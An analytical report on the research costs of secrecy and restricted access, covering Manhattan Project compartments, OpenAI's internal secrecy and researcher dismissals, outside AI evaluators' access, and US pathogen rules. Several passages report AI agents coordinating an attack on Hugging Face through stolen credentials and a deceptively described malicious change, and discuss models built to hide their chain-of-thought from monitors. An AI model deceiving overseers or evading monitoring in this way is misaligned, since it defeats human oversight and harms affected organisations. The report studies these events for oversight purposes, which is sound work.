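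Szilard described a missed connection between two lines of research in his 1944 memo, *Proposed Conversation with Bush*. From the autumn of 1940, administrators prohibited groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey studied how to separate the light isotope of uranium from the heavy one. Szilard and Fermi had already made the relevant measurements, but they had so little contact with Urey that they did not realise the separated isotope would make a small bomb. A few physicists in Britain, who could discuss both subjects, did realise it, and the British government told Washington in mid-1941.

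The memo is good evidence that secrecy contributed to an oversight, because Szilard wrote it before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. It is much weaker evidence that the delay was 18 months. The period from the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941 is about nine months, only half the claimed delay. An early insight can save more than nine months if many later decisions depend on it, but it can also save less, because the factories still take as long to build.

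In his memo, Szilard also blames lost time on the scientists having too little money until December 1941 and on the Chicago laboratory having no authority to obtain its own materials. He says that choosing an unsuitable engineering firm wasted four months. He traces all these problems to the administrators' attitude towards scientists, but freer discussion between laboratories would not have fixed the funding.

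Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, a history of wartime computing, suggests another reason for the oversight. Until the end of 1941, the American programme concentrated on producing bomb material, and it had done little or no work on how neutrons spread through a weapon before the British report arrived. This confirms that the report mattered, but given those priorities, the programme's scientists might have been slow to see the point even if they had talked freely.

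Szilard conceded that nobody could say what scientists would have invented without compartmentalisation. His forecasts were also too pessimistic. He gave little better than even odds to one of the isotope-separation plants and to the new water-cooled reactors, and both worked. Groves was not neutral either. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he kept Szilard under surveillance despite what he called the "barrenness of the results", and in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* he calls Szilard "a distinct menace to our success".

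### How compartments hide a connection

Dividing researchers into compartments can easily separate people whose knowledge is needed for the same discovery. Suppose 100 researchers each know a different fact, and a discovery requires two particular facts. If everyone can talk freely, the two researchers who know those facts can share them. If managers divide the researchers at random into ten compartments of ten, the chance that those two are in the same compartment is 9/99, or about 9%.

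Managers put related work together, and a supervisor who sees two compartments can connect them. Compartments therefore slow research little when managers know which facts belong together, but a lot when nobody has yet discovered the connection. At Columbia, compartments separated two groups that turned out to need each other.

Separating researchers can occasionally help. Szilard told the senators that security rules had stopped American scientists from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process. The Canadians might have copied the American method if they had known it. This is a single case, told by a critic of secrecy, but it suggests that duplicated work is not always wasted.

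### Open discussion inside the fence

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was more open. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought they were essential for solving difficult problems. The Nuclear Museum describes this as an exception for the leading scientists, which stayed "inside the fence". Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reports that Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that some secrecy was obviously necessary, but that he also called scientists' gossip "the lifeblood of physics".

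The arrangement was effectively one large compartment, guarded against outsiders. It suits exploratory research, where people can't say in advance whose knowledge they will need, but it offers little protection against a trusted insider. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Smaller compartments would have limited what he learned from colleagues, but he could still have passed on what he learned from his own work.

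Secrecy towards outsiders also created a danger at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium isotopes. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff there could not learn from written instructions how to measure the light isotope correctly. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against Army policy. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

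The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount can start a deadly reaction. When Feynman went to explain the danger, a colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel changed his mind after five minutes' thought. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants.

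This is one participant's recollection, and Feynman's belief that the plant would have blown up can't be checked. But the episode shows a harm from secrecy that a count of lost days would miss. Evaluators of an AI model could be in a similar position if nobody told them that its training had accidentally rewarded it for what it wrote in its chain of thought. They might follow every testing rule and still trust reasoning that the model had learned to disguise.

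### Feynman's computing group

Feynman also gives figures on how secrecy affected speed. He took over a group that used IBM punch-card machines to calculate what would happen when the bomb exploded. Many of the operators were young soldiers the Army had picked for their engineering ability, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for Feynman to give the soldiers a lecture on what their work was for.

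Feynman describes a complete transformation in the operators, who began to work at night without supervision and invented better methods. They had completed three problems in nine months, and they then completed nine in three months, a ninefold increase in their monthly rate.

Archer's *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (2021) gives a more cautious account. Templeton, writing for the Los Alamos laboratory, reports the time per calculation instead of the number completed.

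| Account | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Archer | Less than one a month | 12 problems in 4 months | More than 3 times |
| Templeton | 3 months per calculation | Less than 3 weeks per calculation | More than 4 times |

Feynman and Archer agree that the group later solved three problems a month, so the main uncertainty is how slowly it worked before.

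The group also began running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, because working on one problem at a time left machines idle. Archer attributes a major part of the increase in output to this change. If it tripled the group's output, then by Feynman's figures everything else accounts for only a further threefold increase. If the earlier rate was close to one problem a month, which Archer's account allows, running problems together could explain nearly all of the increase.

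Other things had changed too. In November 1944 the group started using special IBM machines that could multiply three numbers together, and two of the machines could also divide. In January 1945 the group lost a leader who, according to Feynman, had become absorbed in making a machine print mathematical tables that nobody needed. The operators had also had months of practice.

The timing is some evidence that the lecture helped. Archer thinks it probably took place in April 1945, after a month in which the group had completed no problems. By then the new machines had been running for several months and Feynman had been in charge since January, so those two changes had evidently not been enough. But one month without a completed problem is weak evidence, because long calculations may finish in clusters, and managers are most likely to try something new after a bad month, when some improvement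 would probably follow anyway.

It is also unclear who invented the coloured cards. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's document service, credits Feynman, while Archer credits the operators with finding ways to work more efficiently. The parallel running was also a benefit of the lecture if the operators thought of the cards because they finally understood their work, but not if Feynman would have introduced the cards anyway. A fair test would have compared two similar groups that both used coloured cards, with only one group knowing the purpose of its work.

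A later episode shows more directly how understanding can save time. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had about a month to finish an urgent problem. The operators noticed that an error on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and then spread slowly through the deck. Instead of rerunning all 50 cards, they reran about ten, caught up with the error and corrected it. Operators who didn't know what the numbers meant would probably not have found this method. However, the method depended more on understanding the calculation than on understanding the bomb, which suggests that a manager can sometimes explain enough to speed up the work without revealing the most sensitive facts.

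These operators may have been unusually good at using what they learned. Archer notes that the soldiers' unit had the highest average score in the Army on its general classification test. AI companies also employ very capable people, but most of their researchers already know roughly what their work is for, so they would gain less from a lecture like Feynman's.

Archer's history also gives enough detail to estimate one small delay caused by secrecy. IBM could not know where its machines were going, so it could not send anyone to assemble them. Instead, IBM identified its best maintenance man, who had been drafted, and the Army assigned him to Los Alamos. He arrived three days after the machines, and the scientists had already assembled them by then. Secrecy therefore delayed the group by at most three days and took some of the scientists' time.

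### OpenAI's closed projects

In 2024, OpenAI developed o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, citing a July 2025 Financial Times report, says that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces, and that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. One person told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the approach.

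The remark suggests that a project had only two levels of access. An engineer who needed one fact about o1, such as how its training scored answers, had to join the project fully or do without. An intermediate level of access, with specific results shared with specific teams, would reduce this problem. But the person, who is anonymous, does not say how often it happened or how long anyone waited. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and it is unknown whether open discussion would have led to an earlier release.

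The secrecy had commercial motives as well as safety ones. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says that OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training that model on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had already released o1 before DeepSeek's model came out, so the rival model cannot explain the restrictions on discussing o1. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that OpenAI denied that any particular breach had prompted the security changes.

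### The shared code store

In November 2026, Reuters described almost the opposite problem at OpenAI, in a report carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared store does not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. OpenAI and one of the five people also said the company had restricted access to sensitive research documents.

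The two news reports are compatible, because a company can close a few projects completely and leave the rest open, and some of the practices Reuters described may have changed since. For most engineers, a shared store saves time because they can reuse a colleague's code or trace a fault into another team's work without asking permission. If most of OpenAI's work was this open, the people who complained about o1 may have described an unusual project rather than the company's usual practice.

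The shared repository has also become riskier. Its size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the repository. AI search also makes shared code more useful to OpenAI's own researchers, so they would lose more if the repository were divided now than they would have a few years ago.

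Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. His claim is evidence that at least one former insider thought security would slow the company down, but he doesn't say by how much. It is too strong as a general rule, because OpenAI stopped training for security reasons twice in 2026, and one of Reuters' sources said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. DePue may still be right that companies avoid slowing down for security until an incident forces them to.

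### The dismissal of three safety researchers

*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, which Mint republished, the company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that researcher to disappear.

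OpenAI says it did not fire the three for raising safety concerns, and that an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, also denies leaking anything.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by contacting a third party through unsanctioned channels. He and Balesni say company leaders cited their disappearing messages. OpenAI says it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and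 reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Outsiders cannot settle these disputes because OpenAI has not published its evidence.

### What safety staff need to know and discuss

The designs matter to safety researchers because a new design can make their methods useless. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought. During the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. A team that hears about such a change only after training may have spent months improving a monitor that no longer has much to read. The company will also have already used the computing power to train the model, which makes it less willing to change the design.

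Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. By his account, he circulated the proposal among colleagues and raised it with a senior executive and a member of the board. The three researchers therefore knew enough about the possible designs to object to them. Their case is not evidence that OpenAI hid its plans from safety staff, although it does not show how many of their colleagues knew as much.

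The difficulty was talking to outsiders. A company that gives up a faster design on its own may lose its lead to a competitor, so several companies had to agree to the proposal, and their staff had to discuss it with each other. OpenAI's research leaders accept that keeping models open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment. Balesni says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending him the proposal. Removing secrets can work when discussing a general principle, but it is less useful when an outside expert has to judge whether a particular design would hide reasoning, because the answer depends on the details the company wants to protect.

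OpenAI has good reason to protect its design ideas, because an idea can leak in one conversation, while stealing a model's weights requires copying a very large file. Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff employee-like access also leaves out model architectures. Across the industry, then, the information outsiders would need to assess a planned design is among the hardest for them to get.

The dismissals may also discourage legitimate conversations. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company, and he does not say how many people told him this. The effect is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who are unsure what is allowed may avoid permitted discussions.

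Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. A written list of approved people, topics and messaging channels would take little effort and would protect secrets better than leaving employees to guess. It would not help with topics the company refused to list.

### Which costs have records behind them

The only quantitative evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, and it does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The evidence on OpenAI consists of statements by the company, former employees and journalists' anonymous sources.

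| Claimed cost | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Missed connection at Columbia, 1940–41 | Szilard's wartime memo, with some support from Lewis | How much sooner the bomb would have been ready |
| Slow computing at Los Alamos | Numbers of completed problems | How much of the increase came from the lecture |
| Hidden danger at Oak Ridge | Feynman's recollection | How likely an accident was |
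| Difficulty working around o1 | Unnamed staff | Whether it delayed any research |
| Safety staff afraid to consult outsiders | Korbak's testimony | How many people, and which conversations |

Secrecy between colleagues probably slows some research, since Szilard, Feynman and OpenAI's staff describe similar problems in very different settings. Their testimony isn't enough to estimate the slowdown as a percentage. Szilard's 18 months is the only estimate of a total delay, and the one episode he documented in detail accounts for about half of it.

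## Outside evaluators: how much safety research can be done with narrow access

Safety researchers outside AI companies usually have less access than staff. Many test a model through the same interface customers use and know little about how the company built it. If narrow access is enough for most safety research, these outsiders should have been able to do most of it. In practice, they have learned a lot about what models can do but much less about why models behave as they do.

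### What 66 safety papers used

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted researchers' access into five groups: sampling (sending a model prompts and reading its output), fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, changing those internals, and having background information or materials, such as training data. They recorded which kinds of access 66 safety papers had used and interviewed 12 researchers about their needs.

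They found the papers by starting with safety research published since 2020 by five organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then adding relevant papers that cited it. The table shows how many papers used only an API and what access each field mainly needs, according to the study. Robustness research tests whether a model copes with attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

| Research area | Papers | Used only an API | Main access needs |
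|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, model families, information about the model |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Automated sampling, model families, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning, gradients, output probabilities |

A model family is a set of related models that differ systematically, such as in size. Gradients show how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error.

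None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Evaluators managed best with narrow access because they mostly measure behaviour, and interviewees said evaluators could still do plenty of useful testing with prompts and answers. Some evaluators still wanted to fine-tune models because certain abilities appear only after extra training.

The counts do not prove that the other projects needed more than an API. Company researchers used models built by their own organisation in 26 of their 37 papers, perhaps just because those models were available to them. University researchers did so in only one of 18 papers and used openly published models in ten. An open model gives researchers access to its weights and activations, so it can often replace a closed one when the question isn't about the most capable models.

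The counts also leave out research that nobody did. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said access strongly influenced which projects they pursued. One said their laboratory had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how models keep track of variables, as when a user tells a model to call one thing x and another y. The large open models struggled with this, so the researcher doubted that the models' internals were worth studying. Twelve interviews can't show how often this happens, but they are direct evidence that limited access prevents some projects.

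### When missing information spoils a result

Eight of the 12 interviewees complained that companies told them too little about the models they were testing. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that the model had never had this training. In another case, researchers gave up a comparison between two groups of OpenAI models because they could not tell whether the models differed in only one respect.

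Companies can easily prevent some of these losses without exposing model weights. For example, OpenAI published a list matching the models in its papers to the names in its API, which one interviewee called "hugely helpful". An employee with narrow access could avoid the same problem if colleagues were free to explain how they had trained the model, so the harm from narrow access depends partly on how much the company keeps secret.

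Researchers' need for information also differs by field. Alignment and interpretability researchers told Bucknall and Trager that their work depended on knowing a model's underlying design. Evaluators were less concerned, because tests of a language model's output work much the same way whatever its design.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, interpretability researchers needed deep access but mostly studied small models, because their methods did not yet work well on the largest ones. Lack of access to the best model therefore limited their research little. By 2026, Anthropic could suppress particular internal signals in Mythos Preview during its 24-hour review, so interpretability researchers without access to the newest model are now much more limited in what they can study.

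Evaluation now also requires more than simple prompting. Bucknall and Trager warned that simple prompting might not be enough for models that use tools, and agents now work for hours in environments that an evaluator must build or borrow. Many evaluators also want to read the model's full chain of thought, which the 2023 classification did not list separately.

The larger change is that researchers now use models to do research as well as studying them. Outsiders can fall behind staff in this respect for five reasons:

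- The company may never release its best model.
- It may release the model months after staff begin to use it.
- The public version may have safeguards that refuse legitimate research.
- Outsiders may be unable to pay for as much use as staff get, or may reach a usage limit.
- Staff may fine-tune the model for their own tasks, or build better software around it.

Withholding a model from release is probably the most serious restriction, because outside researchers can't buy access at any price. Better security may not get them access either. Anthropic chose the recipients of Mythos Preview because they maintained important software, so a safety group could not have qualified just by securing its computers.

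A delayed release matters more when models improve quickly. If the uplift from the newest model doubles every d months and outsiders get each model L months late, their uplift is 2^(−L/d) times that of staff. With a three-month delay, outsiders have 84% of the staff's uplift if uplift doubles once a year, and 50% if it doubles every three months.

The effect of safeguards is harder to judge. In mid-2026 some outside researchers complained informally that Claude Fable 5 refused parts of their work, including experiments on toy models, while others doing similar experiments had no trouble. Nobody has published a count of refusals. Cost may be easier to deal with, since donors can pay for computing. Fine-tuning access probably matters least for researchers who only want an assistant, because companies already train their models to help with research, but it is essential for studying how a model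 responds to training.

### The most useful access is often the riskiest

Companies have security reasons for giving outsiders so little access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, compared types of access with the ways someone could abuse them. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts. They rated a risk as high if the access was a primary means of causing the harm, medium if it clearly helped, and low if its contribution was indirect or limited.

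The table shows part of their matrix. The research column combines Bucknall and Trager's findings with METR's later work on evaluation data. A dash means Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

| Access | Research that relies on it | Theft of the model | Copying of know-how | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Nearly all | Medium | Low | – |
| Reading internals | Interpretability | High | Medium | – |
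| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Alignment, interpretability, robustness | Medium | – | High |
| Training data | Explaining a model's behaviour | – | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Checking a company's own tests | – | Medium | Low |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while prompting and evaluation data carry the least. This is a problem for alignment research because nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample involved fine-tuning. However, the matrix groups limited fine-tuning through a service with direct editing of the weights. A company can also give the researcher a separate copy of the model that no customer uses. Tampering would then affect only that copy, although someone could still misuse it if its safeguards were gone.

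Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could work out its approximate weights without much difficulty. A service that lets researchers study activations without holding the weights therefore has to limit how much data they can take away, as RAND's monthly data quota would.

The ratings reflect expert judgement and reported incidents, because nobody knows how often outside evaluators cause such harms. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in emphasising the dangers of sharing their models, but evaluators also took part in the workshops. One of the report's general warnings is that attackers may steal an evaluator's credentials, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

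### How limited time lowers a result

An evaluator with the right permissions may still have too little time to use them. In the outside test of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem, lack of time limited the number of experiments. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights and might have found the fifth with more attempts.

If a model has a 20% chance of finding a particular insight on each attempt, it has a 49% chance of finding it at least once in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. A tester with time for only three attempts would often conclude that the model couldn't find it. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may be more reliable than either score, provided both models faced the same limits.

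A short test is therefore better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. This matters for safety because a company may rely on a low score to justify wider use of the model. The company's own evaluators can have the same problem if they get access only shortly before a decision.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, investigate at its offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because of gaps in the data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report by Redwood and METR, describes what they found. Greenblatt is the outside researcher whose contacts with staff later featured in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

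They examined activity between 26 June and 13 July, including the reasoning of agents that had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. They could not read all the records in the time available, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The analysis used about $400,000 of tokens at public prices, which OpenAI paid for. Sol had played a small part in the attack.

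The AI analysis was sometimes misleading. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI summary did not make the deception clear, and a second AI review described the summary as possibly too harsh. The investigators had no specific evidence that either was deliberately misleading. With more time, they could have read more of the original records and relied less on the AI summaries.

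The investigators also could not run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not give it the same task under different conditions to test what had caused the behaviour. Critics also pointed out that the seven questions the investigators had agreed to did not cover why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

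OpenAI's restriction on this model is a clear example of a security measure delaying safety research. The company had good reason to isolate a model that had attacked another organisation, but withdrawing it from all researchers prevented the most direct experiments on what had gone wrong. Letting a small team run the model in a sealed environment would have been riskier, but might have made those experiments possible. Because OpenAI encrypted the model, it may still be able to allow the experiments later.

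Redactions seem to have been a smaller problem. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Hurel and colleagues rate training data as a high risk for copying know-how, so companies are likely to resist this request more than a request for transcripts.

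### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's rule that staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

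Not knowing the architecture makes it harder for METR to assess planned designs, but it should matter little when METR tests what a model does, as the evaluators Bucknall and Trager interviewed suggest.

METR also has more freedom to publish than most outsiders. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

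Anthropic plans two lower tiers for other evaluators. In the lowest tier, an organisation investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working in this tier on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

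These rules follow a dispute over who controls the results. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Negotiating publication takes time that employees mostly save, since they can give an internal warning without first agreeing on what may be published.

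### Which findings needed wide access

Outsiders have learned a lot about models' capabilities with little more than the ability to run them. METR has repeatedly tested models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such tests do not generally require the weights, though they may need a special version of the model. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards.

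Finding weaknesses in a company's internal monitoring requires much broader access to its systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. A customer could not have run these tests, because the systems monitor agents inside the company.

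To assess a company's account of its own risks, evaluators need documents and conversations with staff. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of the February 2026 report on automated research, METR also asked more than two dozen questions. That report relied substantially on unpublished evidence that prompting a model could not have revealed, including internal evaluations and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

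The July investigation needed transcripts to establish how the agents had cooperated. Even perfect access to the models afterwards would not have replaced the transcripts, because a new run might have gone differently. But the investigators would probably have needed both the transcripts and the main model to establish why the agents behaved as they did.

None of these findings seems to have required researchers to take away a copy of the weights. This supports the view that companies can restrict weights tightly and still allow much useful safety research. But it is weak evidence about interpretability research, because METR mainly studies behaviour and risk. It also does not support giving safety researchers only a chat window, since the most revealing work needed internal records, staff who could answer questions, and time inside the company.

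### Why outsiders are an imperfect stand-in for staff

Employees might lose less from narrow access than outsiders' experience suggests. A restricted employee can often still ask a colleague how a model works, use the company's computing clusters and read internal documents. Outsiders may lack all of these, so some of their difficulties come from limited information or money rather than limited access to the model. They are also more exposed to sudden changes. For example, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations for several weeks but paused its own only briefly.

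Evidence from outside evaluators could also understate what employees would lose. Outsiders choose questions they can answer with the access they have, and their published work doesn't show the projects they avoided. An employee who loses access halfway through a study may have to abandon work designed around a particular model. Staff also tend to use the newest model every day in their research, whereas an outside evaluator may study it for three weeks and do the rest with a public model.

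Companies also choose which outsiders get access, and they probably prefer organisations they already trust. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies provide the access and tokens it uses. An evaluator in this position might ask for less access than its research needs, to protect its relationship with the companies. There is no evidence that METR has done so.

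## Two cases from biology in which the cost of access rules was measured

Interviews with outside researchers show that some drop projects because of restricted access, but not how much research is lost as a result. Two teams have tried to measure this loss in biology. One compared papers per research dollar on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States restricted who could handle these pathogens. The other studied what happened when academics could suddenly use certain laboratory mice without a burdensome licence. The pathogen study reports the larger effect, but the mouse study gives much better evidence that access was the cause.

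### Who needed clearance, and what laboratories had to record

The American rules on access to dangerous pathogens began with a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria in 1995. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, bought three vials using a forged letterhead. No law prohibited him from having them. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received certain dangerous pathogens, but not if they only kept them. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, and the list it got was probably incomplete.

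Two laws then tightened control over these pathogens and toxins, which the government calls select agents. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from possessing them, including people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users and most nationals of countries the government considers supporters of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register any select agents they possessed. Laboratories could give access only to people with a legitimate need, and had to send the government those people's names and identifying details, such as fingerprints. The Attorney General assessed the risk each person posed, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided whether to grant access. Morse, who works there, writes that by the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 registered facilities and 13,000 people.

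Scientists complained most about paperwork. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that they had to record the exact volume of each sample, even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. Some said their work took twice as long as a result. Laboratories also spent research money on cameras, guards and walls.

New staff had to wait longer. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an American army laboratory, told Grant that in 1998 it took her about a month to get clearance for the highest-security area. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months for background checks and psychological and medical tests before they could start training in a lower-security area. The two laws do not account for all of this delay, because the Army had added its own rules. According to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, other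 government agencies that work with select agents did the same.

### Papers per million dollars

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for signs of harm in the published research. They divided the number of papers on each organism by the research funding awarded for it, which gives papers per million dollars. The inverse gives the cost per paper. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the select agent list.

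The first two columns of figures below are the study's results as Morse reports them, and the rest follow by division.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Cost after ÷ cost before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 |
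| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 |

Dias and colleagues summarise this as about a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, put the increase at "maybe a factor of 5" for anthrax and maybe 2 for Ebola.

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, although the new rules did not cover it. If the same trend affected all three organisms, dividing by the control's 1.5-fold increase removes it. This leaves an increase of about 3.8 times (5.7/1.5) for anthrax and about 1.5 times (2.3/1.5) for Ebola. However, in *Study*, an article for Discover magazine, Moseman quotes a report that the control's output per dollar "stayed the same", in which case no correction is needed. The correction matters most for Ebola, where it removes more than half of the increase.

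### Why the rules cannot explain the whole increase

The government increased funding for research on potential bioweapons at the same time as it restricted access to these agents. Morse accepts that the rules alone cannot explain the higher cost per paper. A field that suddenly receives much more money has to train newcomers and equip laboratories before it can publish more, and some of the money may go to developing vaccines or drugs, which produces few papers whatever the access rules.

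The *Klebsiella* control does not solve this problem. It can account for changes that affected microbiology in general, such as rising salaries, but *Klebsiella* was not a bioterrorism priority and so presumably had no comparable surge in funding. A better control would be a pathogen that received the same sudden funding without the new rules, but one would be hard to find because the government was funding research on the same organisms it regulated.

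A simple model shows how much the surge could explain. Suppose that the number of papers grows with the square root of funding, so that four times the money produces twice as many papers, at twice the cost per paper. To account for all of the corrected increase in cost, Ebola funding would have to have grown 1.5² ≈ 2.3 times as much as *Klebsiella* funding, and anthrax funding 3.7² ≈ 14 times as much. If returns diminish more slowly and papers grow as funding to the power of 0.7, the required ratios are about 4 and 78. The surge could therefore plausibly explain the whole Ebola result. To explain the anthrax result, it would have to be very large, though a small field that suddenly becomes a national priority can grow that much.

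Publication delays can also make productivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that funding rises from $1 million to $4 million a year, that every million still produces 17 papers, and that each paper appears three years after its grant. For the first three years, the field publishes 17 papers a year on $4 million, or about four per million. Over the first six years, the average is about 11 per million. Matching papers to earlier grants can reduce this error, but it requires guessing the delay.

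The paperwork and the longer clearances make it likely that the rules raised costs, but the two- to fivefold figure probably exaggerates their effect.

### People and collaborations after the laws

Dias and colleagues found that after 2002, more researchers published on anthrax and Ebola, newcomers entered the field faster, and more organisations worked together. Contrary to the team's expectation, research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access.

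Author turnover rose in select agent research but not in *Klebsiella* research. Scientists may have left because of the rules, or newcomers may have come for the money and moved on when their grants ended. In either case, researchers who leave sooner spend a larger share of their stay waiting for clearance. A wait of seven and a half months takes up 21% of a three-year stay and 42% of an 18-month stay, although researchers can do other work in the meantime.

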